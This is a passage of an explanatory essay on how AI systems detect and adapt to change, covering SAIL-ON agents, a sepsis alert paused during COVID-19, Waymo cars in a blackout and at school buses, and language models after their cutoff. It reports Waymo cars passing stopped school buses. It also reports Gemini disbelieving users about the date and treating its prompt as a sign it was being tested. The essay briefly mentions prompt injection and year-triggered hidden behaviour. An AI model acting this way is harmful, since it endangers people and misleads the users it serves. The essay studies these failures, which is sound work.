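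- If an action has no effect, it may try again, try while holding a tool, or try related actions and objects.
- If all this fails, it uses a method called RAPid-Learn to learn a new skill by reinforcement learning.

RAPid-Learn rewards the agent for achieving what the failed action used to achieve, provided that the planner can then finish the task, so the agent doesn't have to relearn the whole task. It also directs exploration towards whatever is new. Goel and colleagues tested it on four changes that they had designed to need it, so this was not a hidden test. The agent made the pogo stick in 0% to 5% of attempts without RAPid-Learn and in 10% to 59% with it.

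Another change added a new species of birch that yielded no rubber. Without RAPid-Learn, the agent failed whenever its planner chose a birch. With RAPid-Learn, it learned to cut down all the birches, so the planner could choose only oaks. This solved the problem without any rule about which trees give rubber.

### Detection without recovery, and recovery without detection

In the full test, Goel and colleagues compared several versions of the agent on 288 changes:

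| Version | Correctly detected | False alarm | Pogo stick made after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and rule-based exploration | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With the behaviour detector | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With RAPid-Learn | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The version that detected the most changes made the fewest pogo sticks. Goel and colleagues suggest that RAPid-Learn altered the surroundings as it explored, and other characters reacted. The behaviour detector then reported these reactions as another novelty, and the agent spent more time exploring. But they ran each version only once, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

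Detection and recovery rates differ much more for particular kinds of change. When the environment changed, for example when wind pushed the agent around, the simplest version detected the change in 92.2% of trials but completed the task in 41.1% of attempts. When other characters behaved differently, it detected the change in 61.1% of trials but completed the task in 94.4% of attempts.

One success of the second kind was a coincidence. The rival began to collect diamonds first, which could have left the agent with none. The agent did well without noticing the change because its planner already put diamonds early in its plans. When Goel and colleagues added the behaviour detector, the agent noticed what the rival was doing and went for the diamonds deliberately.

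Holder, Langley and colleagues similarly report that, across the programme as a whole, recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, because some agents worked in ways that did not rely on the details that changed. An agent also has to divide limited time between looking for changes and dealing with them.

The overall Tufts scores are seriously limited as evidence about hidden changes because they combine the 72 changes that the evaluators concealed with 216 that the developers knew about while building the agent. Goel and colleagues tested the image detector separately on changes from an outside team. Its developers had set its threshold using changes they knew about, at a level where it wrongly flagged 19.4% of ordinary episodes. It wrongly flagged 29.5% on the outside team's material, so the threshold did not control false alarms as well as the developers would have expected.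 The detector also caught more of the real changes, 84.9% compared with 66.5%, so the hidden changes may have been easier to see.

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. In the three runs that contained no change, the version with the behaviour detector raised false alarms in three of 150 episodes, but these spoiled two of the three runs. At that rate, 2% per episode, an agent has a 22% chance of at least one false alarm in 12 ordinary episodes and a 64% chance in 50. SAIL-ON's trials had fairly short ordinary phases, so a detector that did well in them might still often interrupt a system in daily use.

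### What people supplied

Each agent did some of its own noticing and updating, using materials that people had prepared.

| Agent | Sign of a change | Diagnosis | Update | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTACON | Lasting shift in surprise | When it began | Retrains its classifier | List of activities, practice novelties, correct answers |
| HYDRA | Failed expectations | Which part of the model is wrong | Edits the model | Planning model, list of tasks and their priorities |
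| WorldCloner | Same rule fails twice | Which rule is wrong | Revises the rule and practises | The number of failures required |
| Tufts agent | Failed prediction, action or plan | Which action or object is involved | Revises an action or learns a skill | Initial knowledge, menu of responses, time limits |

People also set every agent's goal. The Tufts agent began with enough knowledge to predict every interaction in the unchanged world. Its software described most of its surroundings in ready-made symbols, so the agent did not have to recognise a tree from pixels. OTACON received a running score of its own accuracy, a direct sign of trouble that a deployed system may not get.

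Developers prepared their agents partly by guessing what might change. OTACON's developers invented practice novelties to decide how often it should retrain. HYDRA's tasks for the pogo-stick game include opening chests and attempting to mine unfamiliar objects, which it tries when its usual tasks don't produce a pogo stick. Mohan and colleagues advise designers to include as many relevant features of the environment in the planning model as is feasible, since any of them might change and HYDRA can't repair a feature, such as gravity, if the model omits it.

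Limiting an agent's search to save time can rule out the solution. In one change to the pogo-stick game, the agent could no longer collect rubber from a tap on a tree and had to break the tap instead. To keep the search short, Goel and colleagues had stopped the agent from trying alternatives to any action that involved two objects, here the tap and the tree, so it didn't try breaking the tap and usually gave up. It succeeded only in the rare cases when the rival cut down the tree, because it then broke the tap to move it to another tree and unexpectedly got rubber.

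### Unforeseen by whom

Strictly speaking, the changes in SAIL-ON were only partly unforeseen, because developers knew that their agents would face some change and the programme had classified the possible types. Developers could also rely on the form of the trials. Mohan and colleagues state that they assumed each trial would have one change, which would occur between episodes and then persist.

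Expecting a change makes it easier to notice. Suppose an agent sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if something has changed as if nothing has. If the odds of a change were 1 to 20 beforehand, they are now 5 to 1, and the agent should be 83% sure that something has changed. If the odds were 1 to 1,000, as they might be in a quiet house, the same evidence should make it only 9% sure. Developers who know that a trial will almost certainly contain a change can set a lower threshold for reporting one than would make sense in ordinary use.

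Still, expecting some action to stop working is very different from expecting birches to yield no rubber. Holder, Eaves and colleagues say that because of the secrecy, OTACON's developers prepared it for new kinds of activity, not knowing that the tests would contain none. When an agent handled a concealed change, it found the particular response using a general search method that its developers had supplied. By Chollet's standard that is real generalization, though limited, because the changes had to fit categories the agent already had. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their agent cannot handle a change that requires a new basic category.

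Holder, Langley and colleagues consider it essential to keep the changes secret, but say that this makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify. Goel and colleagues list changes that RAPid-Learn helped with, and describe one only as "Concealed". Scores are also hard to compare across tests, because nobody has found a clear way to measure in advance how difficult a change will be. Comparing agents with people helps a little. In one evaluation team's set of altered Angry Birds levels, people adapted better than the agents.

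The evaluators had thought of every change they introduced. Holder, Langley and colleagues concede that a true open-world task is one nobody has considered yet, even in simulation, and no team can put such a task in a test.

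## A hospital alert in the pandemic and driverless taxis in a power cut

Systems in everyday use encounter changes that no evaluator chose. In spring 2020, a hospital's early-warning software encountered a new disease. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco while hundreds of driverless taxis were on the road. Both systems relied on people to respond to their messages, and in each case a single event produced more messages than those people could comfortably handle.

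### More alerts from fewer patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who heads the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of the patient developing sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital set its alert threshold at 6, so even if the scores are accurate, most alerts close to that threshold will be false.

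When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Nurses at the Michigan hospital began to report that they were getting more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They lined up the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case and allowed at most one alert per patient per day:

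| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Part of the rise in the last column comes from having fewer patients. If patients who never set off alerts had gone home and nothing else had changed, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, but their share would have risen from 9.4% to 14.4%. The other six percentage points come from 410 additional alerts a day, which must have had some other cause.

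### Sicker patients or a misleading fever

The extra alerts have the same two possible explanations as the extra alarms in the machine example. More patients may really have been developing sepsis, or the signs the model relied on may have come to mean something else. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) favour the second explanation in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh was an author of both papers, but Wong and colleagues say only that the increase could have come from such a shift, and they did not measure the model's accuracy.

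*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers another sepsis model and 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 62% of the stays with sepsis and 12.4% of those without it. That was about 14% of all stays, with six false alerts for every true one. If the share of stays with an alert doubled, the proportion of correct alerts would depend heavily on the cause. If the increase came entirely from more sepsis, sepsis would have to affect about 32% of stays, nearly ten times as many as before, and 70% of alerts would be correct. If it came entirely from more false alarms, their rate would only have to rise from 12.4% to 27%, and 7% of alerts would be correct.

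Staff at Michigan's hospital had better evidence than the number of alerts because they were examining the patients. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for differences between a model's output and their own judgement, and give this case as an example.

The hospital also had reasons to pause the alerts even if they were accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections, so it might not suit a patient with COVID-19. Alerts can also be disruptive when staff are short of time. Still, if the alerts had become more accurate, some patients may have missed an early warning because of the pause, and counting alerts cannot show whether this happened.

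People did all the adapting. Nurses noticed the change, and the committee, chaired by one of the letter's authors, decided what to do. The model kept applying the same rule to whatever data it received. The hospital responded by no longer using the model's output. Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused its alerts.

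### What a monitor can detect without knowing the outcome

A hospital could use software to watch for such changes. Engineers call a change over time in a model's data or performance "drift". A drift monitor compares recent data with data from a reference period. It can check the model's inputs, such as temperatures and ages, or its outputs, such as the share of patients with an alert. Both checks can run without outcome labels, which here are records of which patients developed sepsis. Those records come later and are needed to check the model's accuracy.

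Wong and colleagues' figures can be used to test a simple monitor. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with an alert averaged 9.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.43 percentage points. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here is 10.3%. The share passed that limit in the second week of the pandemic, when it reached 10.6%. Under the same rule, the number of alerts would have stayed just below its limit in the third week and passed it in the fourth, the same week that Michigan's hospital acted on its nurses' reports. A single hospital's figures would vary more than these combined ones, so its monitor would probably have been slower or given more false alarms.

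The earlier alarm would have been correct, but the hospital could not have decided what to do from it alone. In the second week, nurses received no more alerts than usual, and the share had risen only because there were fewer patients. If the hospital had switched off the model then, it would have lost the warnings without saving the nurses any work.

A monitor that checks only a model's inputs and outputs can also miss a harmful change. If the mix of temperatures, ages and test results stays the same but a fever now usually has a different cause, the inputs and scores will look normal while the model's accuracy falls. In the pandemic, the mix of patients changed too, which made the shift easier to detect.

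Outcome labels can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of sepsis, which hospitals are paid more to treat than other conditions. This has led to a measurable rise in recorded sepsis. A model tested against those records might appear to miss more cases even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Finlayson and colleagues list these among others:

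- If a software update has altered the definition of a variable, staff may need to correct how the model reads it.
- If a disease has become more common, they can adjust the scores to match.
- If a new treatment has changed patients' risks, they should retrain the model on data from after its introduction.
- After an unexpected event such as a new disease, they may have to switch the model off for a time.

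A monitor may give the same alarm in all four cases. For the fourth, the authors say only that the response will depend on the specific cause.

Retraining needs new labels, and unlabelled data may be a poor substitute. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period. A model trained on labelled data from 2008–2016 plus 1,500 unlabelled samples from the later years missed about as many cases as one trained on the labelled data alone.

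In a sudden crisis, the new labels may not exist yet. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of over 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, notes that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how much the data would change. It concludes that such adjustments could only have been made afterwards.

### Who watches the model

Hospitals were mainly responsible for noticing such changes. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reported that hospitals could use Epic's tool without a prior review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator. About 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017, but no formal system monitored its performance across them. If a nurse noticed a problem and prompted one hospital to act, the others might not be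 told.

Finlayson and colleagues recommend that each hospital have a governance committee, an easy way for staff to report concerns, and software that checks models automatically. The committee should also hear in advance about planned changes, such as a new scanner or records system. When a hospital introduces a model in a new setting, they suggest running it silently first, so that staff can compare its scores with patients' outcomes before anyone acts on the scores. A hospital could do the same with a model it has paused, and use the results to decide when to turn the alerts back on.

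It is less clear how well such arrangements work in practice. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that most researchers have tested clinical models on past records, and that the models' performance in live use remains understudied.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. The cars contact remote staff when they are unsure what to do. The staff answer questions and give guidance, but the car does the driving.

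On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis for dark traffic lights. In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop and the first to arrive goes first. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

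Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests from the cars rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to the depot.

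Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and were of a kind California counts as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though some reports gave 1,593 as the number of cars. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, since the streets were also congested. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

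The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been more than four crossings per stop. The cars could evidently recognise a dark signal and usually respond appropriately.

The cars that did get stuck delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that emergency officials called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was in the way of a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

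Waymo's developers had foreseen traffic lights going out, but they had not adequately prepared for hundreds of cars sending requests for confirmation about them at once. The company says its confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller power cuts. No individual car could have detected the larger problem, because at any one junction it would have appeared only as a slow reply.

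### Why the requests piled up

Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That can be enough if the cars have unrelated problems. Suppose each car needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, 30 cars will need help at any moment, and the number will almost never exceed 50. A power cut makes many cars need help at the same time, so the usual average no longer predicts how many will need it.

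A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly delays can appear. Let N be the number of cars in the dark area, T the time each one drives between requests, and μ the number of requests that staff can answer per minute. If the cars ask faster than staff can answer, the average time that a car stands still for each request is

N/μ − T

Suppose there are 600 cars and 40 staff who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If each car drives for ten minutes between requests, the staff can keep up. If each car drives for only five minutes, it stands still for 600/80 − 5 = 2.5 minutes per request. A third of the cars, or 200, are therefore standing still at any moment, even though the staff still take only half a minute over each request.

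In the example, either doubling the staff or halving the requests would end the queue. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who used to advise the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company's representatives could not give numbers.

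Waymo also reduced the need for cars to send requests about dark signals. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which informs cars there that signals may be dark. Previously, each car had to identify the change for itself at every junction. The company also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests, so that its staff can respond sooner. The alert is a drift monitor for the fleet and, like a hospital's, needs no outcome labels.

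Better information may not clear a jam that has already formed. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre that studies technology, some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then have to move certain cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

### Stopped for the bus, then driving on

In the power cut, cars waited when they should probably have moved, but some Waymo cars have also failed to stop for school buses. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until it has finished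 loading or unloading. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a student was still in the road during one of them.

The cars had detected the buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), they were stopping or had stopped, then set off again before the bus turned off its lights or folded away its stop arm. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation. The company had designed its cars not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A waiting car could determine that it was obstructing the bus and drive on to clear the way.

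School buses are an ordinary part of traffic. Waymo's developers had provided for them but evidently had not foreseen how two of their own rules would interact. The car had nothing to flag as unusual, because its behaviour was correct under those rules. Someone outside the system had to compare that behaviour with the law.

A software release on 20 August introduced the fault. Waymo finished updating the cars with a fix on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 cars in December. The school district reported five violations in November that followed software updates, and asked Waymo not to operate around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the company refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous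 vehicle safety, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend operations while its cars are known to be breaking the rules.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had updated every car. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also quotes Waymo as saying that it had improved the cars' behaviour and received no citations since March.

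Another Waymo recall is similar. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might only slow down after detecting a flooded lane that it could not safely cross. In such cases the car detected the relevant change but responded to it inadequately.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and two stop arms out. Other vehicles drove past the bus. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), this prompted the car to send remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus with the arms still extended. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026)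 reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus in clear weather.

The car had detected a conflict in its evidence and asked the right question, so it did its part in identifying the situation well. Its update was wrong because the person's answer was wrong. The NTSB, the federal safety board, is still investigating the cause. Whatever it finds, a system that defers to people on a question can't be more reliable on that question than the answers they give.

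### Three ways of dividing the work

| Case | Who noticed | Who diagnosed | Who updated | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Nurses | Hospital staff | A committee, by pausing the alerts | 3–4 weeks from the first COVID-19 patient |
| Dark traffic signals | The car | The car, sometimes with remote staff | The car | Usually brief, but minutes or more in the power cut |
| School buses | A television station and school districts | Waymo | Waymo's engineers | About 3 months from the faulty release, with violations afterwards |

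People can recognise problems that nobody built a system to look for, as Michigan's nurses did, but they need to be watching, and the hospital had staff beside every patient. A driverless taxi may have nobody inside who knows the rule it is breaking, so its faults can continue until a camera or a bystander records them. NHTSA considered it highly likely that there had been other incidents like the first it investigated, given how far Waymo's cars drive.

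A system that requests help can get it within seconds, but only for problems it detects. The confirmation checks were useful at dark signals because the car detected its own uncertainty. In the original school-bus fault, the car was wrong without registering uncertainty, so a rule to request help when uncertain would have made no difference.

### When to ask

By Chollet's standard, a car that needs confirmation is not flexible, because it requires further human intervention. But a good human driver would also ask a police officer at a confusing junction. Asking is sensible when someone else has better information and there is time to get it. Wang's definition, which requires a sensible adjustment but not success, seems to allow for asking.

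The choice can be put as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the system's own decision would be wrong, e the probability that it would still be wrong after asking, L the loss from a mistake, and c the cost of asking, including the wait. The system should ask if

(p − e) × L > c

Suppose the penalty for a mistake at a dark junction is 1,000 points, and asking for confirmation reduces the car's chance of making one from 1% to 0.2%. Asking reduces the expected penalty by 8 points. The car should therefore ask if the penalty for a short wait is 1 point, but not if the penalty for a long wait in the path of an ambulance is 20 points, even though it is equally uncertain in both cases.

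The power cut probably increased the harm caused by asking and reduced the benefit. Waits became longer, and each stationary car did more harm on a crowded street. A car with information about the power cut would also have had more reason to treat a dark signal as out of order. If that information reduced its chance of a mistake to 0.3%, asking would save only 1 point. If a car always asks at the same level of doubt, its decision doesn't account for the harm caused by waiting, which depends on what all the other cars are doing.

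The formula also explains why asking went badly at the school bus. If the remote worker is more likely to be wrong than the car, e is larger than p and asking does harm even if the answer comes at once. The car also had an easy alternative: it could stay where it was until the bus folded away its arms. The law requires cars to wait behind a school bus, but waiting in a junction may block an ambulance, so "stop and ask" is safer in some places than in others.

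One answer can sometimes apply to many cases. Once staff had confirmed that signals across a district were out, they largely knew the answer when the next car sent a request about one of them. The car still had to check for traffic and pedestrians, but it could do that with its own sensors. If a system applies each answer only to the case that prompted it, the people it relies on have to diagnose the same change repeatedly.

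## A language model after its training data ends

On 17 November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's new language model, Gemini 3, that the year was 2025, and the model disputed this. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it dismissed his attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) places the test one day before the model's release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the training data ran only through 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. Once it could look up current information, it accepted the date and apologised.

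Time passes for every model after its training. Google's developers certainly knew that people would use Gemini 3 after 2024, but they could not foresee many of the events that would happen in the meantime.

### Why the weights contain no clock

A frozen model calculates the same next-word probabilities for a given text on the day of its release and a year later. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model doesn't even have access to how long it has been writing its current answer. The same 200 tokens (words or parts of words) might take 4 seconds on one machine and 20 on another.

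A model's weights reflect when people wrote its training text. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next word was more likely to be a past verb form, such as "was", or a present or future one. The first year for which a present or future form was more likely is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data.

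The actual date has to come from outside the model. Developers of some models put it in the system prompt, the text that the harness places before the user's first message. With the date, a model can know that time has passed since its training data ended, but not what has changed. A search tool can supply that information if the model or the harness uses it and the model believes the results.

### Mistaking the present for a trick

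In training data that ends in 2024, almost any text that describes events of late 2025 as having already happened is fiction or a mistake. A model that still applies this pattern after deployment has some reason to doubt a news article from late 2025.

A system that expects a change needs less evidence to accept that one has happened, as in DARPA's trials. A model that starts out almost sure it is still 2024 may therefore stay doubtful after reading a genuine article from 2025. More articles from the same user add little evidence, because the user could have faked them all.

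A model would do better to expect from the start that time has passed since its training data ended. Developers usually release a model months after that point, and for Gemini 3 the gap was over ten months. A model could therefore infer, before seeing any evidence of the date, that a conversation with a member of the public is probably taking place after its cutoff.

Search results help because the user doesn't control them, but Gemini 3 sometimes treated them as suspect too. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from February 2026, quotes the reasoning the model displayed while answering ordinary questions. When the blogger asked who leads the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but its reasoning described the search results as looking like "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it treated the date in its prompt as further evidence that it was being tested.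 *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes the model treating a newsletter about recent events as fiction.

These examples come from individual users, so they don't establish how often the problem occurs. But they show that a model can reach a correct answer through reasoning that treats the present as hypothetical. A model may also apologise for getting the date wrong and then make the same mistake. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user's report from April 2025, describes an earlier model that attributed 2025 dates to a faulty computer clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised and then described 3 April 2025 as about a year away.

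Some suspicion is useful because people try to deceive models. A reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether the model's disbelief was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that attackers can trigger hidden behaviour by changing the year a model infers. But a model that rejects whatever seems unlikely will also reject true reports of unlikely events. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model labelled a video of a real construction accident as fake because it judged the injury "highly improbable".

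### Knowing what one no longer knows

To decide when to search, a model needs some idea of when its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which their scores dropped. Grok-4's answers indicated a cutoff in late 2024, which matched its developer's statement, but the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, although its answers indicated September 2023 and its developer had declared July 2024.

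A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date suggests. On a scale from 0 to 2, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for events after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that different stages of training may have covered different periods.

Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95.1% of the questions about events after its second drop, which is desirable for a model without search. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% of the questions about events after its cutoff, although it averaged 0.19 on those questions. In *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, models acknowledged their cutoff less than 30% of the time on average.

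Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model applied older, less protective US limits and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The European Union had set a stricter limit in February 2024, after the model's probable cutoff. Unlike questions about news, this one contained no hint that the answer might have changed.

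A model may contain more information about which of its facts are outdated than its answers show. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested six models on who held posts such as head of government or football coach. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate facts that had changed since training from those that had not. Given one of each, the probe scored the changed fact higher 83% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. Existing methods, which look for signs of uncertainty or error, did so 49% to 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The models were about as confident in outdated answers as in current ones.

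Elbadry and colleagues also put identical questions to pairs of models, about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The probe nearly always gave the higher score to the older model, so it was not just reacting to the wording. Since no model can contain information about events after its data ended, the signal may reflect how recently the data confirmed a fact, or how often the holders of such posts change. The researchers needed a record from 2026 to train the probe. They found that the signal is normally too weak to affect the model's answers, so the model does not act on it unaided, although a harness could use it to decide when to search.

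### Updating from text in the conversation

In-context adaptation begins when a message, search result or system prompt gives the model new information, and it lasts only while that text remains in the input. Karpathy's conversation with Gemini changed its answers about the date but not its weights, so the next user started with the same model he had.

Even when a model is told the current year in a conversation, it may apply that information only partly. van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 years, putting each in the system prompt of a small model they had trained to use such prompts. When asked for the current year, the model gave the right one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For example, when the prompt set the year to 2058, the model said it was 2058 but changed tense at 2030. The best of the larger models matched its tenses to the prompt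 for 53.3% of the years.

The years in this test ran from 1900 to 2250, whereas a real model usually has to adjust for a gap of only a year or two. The tense of the next word in a fragment is also weak evidence about how a model would reason through a task. But the result suggests that asking a model about an update isn't enough to check whether the update worked.

A model that can search still has to choose among conflicting pages. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions whose answers change. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, answering 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it.

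To find out why models failed, researchers gave a model only the pages that contained the answer and asked again. If it succeeded, they restored the other pages, and if it then failed, they concluded that those pages had distracted it. For the two best systems, failures after retrieval were a bigger problem than failures to find the evidence, and distraction was the main reason.

Even the newest page can lead a model to the wrong answer. If the question is who has won the most awards for Album of the Year, a 2026 page may correctly name Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins. But sound engineers can win the award too, so the person with the most wins may not be an artist. Other recent pages may repeat old information. Of the errors Hu and colleagues found in the testers' reference answers, 76% arose because the correct answer had since changed.

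### Notes that outlast a conversation

With written memory, the harness stores information from one session as text and puts some of it into the prompt in a later session. The harness may follow a rule about what to save or let the model choose. The notes stay the same until something edits or deletes them, so they can go out of date, like weights.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice this. In one of their 400 scenarios, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped. The researchers placed the two conversations among many unrelated ones and tested each model in three ways. One question asked whether the user still cycled. Another asked for a bicycle maintenance plan on the assumption that the user still rode every day. The last simply asked for a commuting plan. Gemini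 3.1 Pro, which read the full history, did best:

| What the question required | New information about the same fact | New information about a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the old belief is outdated | 92% | 69% |
| Rejecting a request that assumes the old belief | 30% | 14% |
| Using the new situation in a plan | 71% | 55% |

In at least 21% of scenarios in the first column, the model must have recognised the outdated belief when asked but not used the new information in its plan. The broken leg belongs in the second column, because the model has to work out that an injury affects the commute. This is the frame problem again, since a change in one fact may affect any number of others.

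Some test scenarios may be too demanding. In one, a user finds a scorpion in their boot, and the model is meant to infer that they no longer live in Portland, but they could just be on holiday. It would be reasonable for the model to stay unsure, though it might be marked as failing.

Adding memory software helped less than one might expect. Chao and colleagues tested five such systems with an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and the best scored 17.8%. When new evidence arrived, that system found the corresponding old note in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those notes for an update. The researchers then built a prototype that must decide, whenever new information arrives, whether to keep, retire or replace each affected note or mark it as unknown. With the same model, the prototype raised the score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Its designers chose when it looks for changes and supplied the categories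 of personal information it uses.

Deleting every outdated note would also be a mistake. An old note may remain true as history even when it should no longer guide decisions, and a model may introduce errors by repeatedly rewriting notes (*PACMI*, 2026).

### Changing the weights

Training changes weights in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on some examples. In test-time training, a system does this while working on a task, using examples from the task itself. CompressARC, the small network that trains from scratch on each ARC puzzle, is an extreme case. Such a system is usually designed to train on every task, so it doesn't have to notice that anything has changed. It also usually discards the new weights afterwards. A model could train on this morning's news in a similar way, but someone or something would have to choose the news and decide whether to keep the result.

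When developers retrain a model, they choose the data and can test the new version before releasing it. The changes then reach every user and last until the next version. Developers can also train a model in deliberately altered environments, which gives it practice in adapting but no information about recent events.

| Way of updating | What starts it | How long it lasts | Who chooses the data | Who checks the result |
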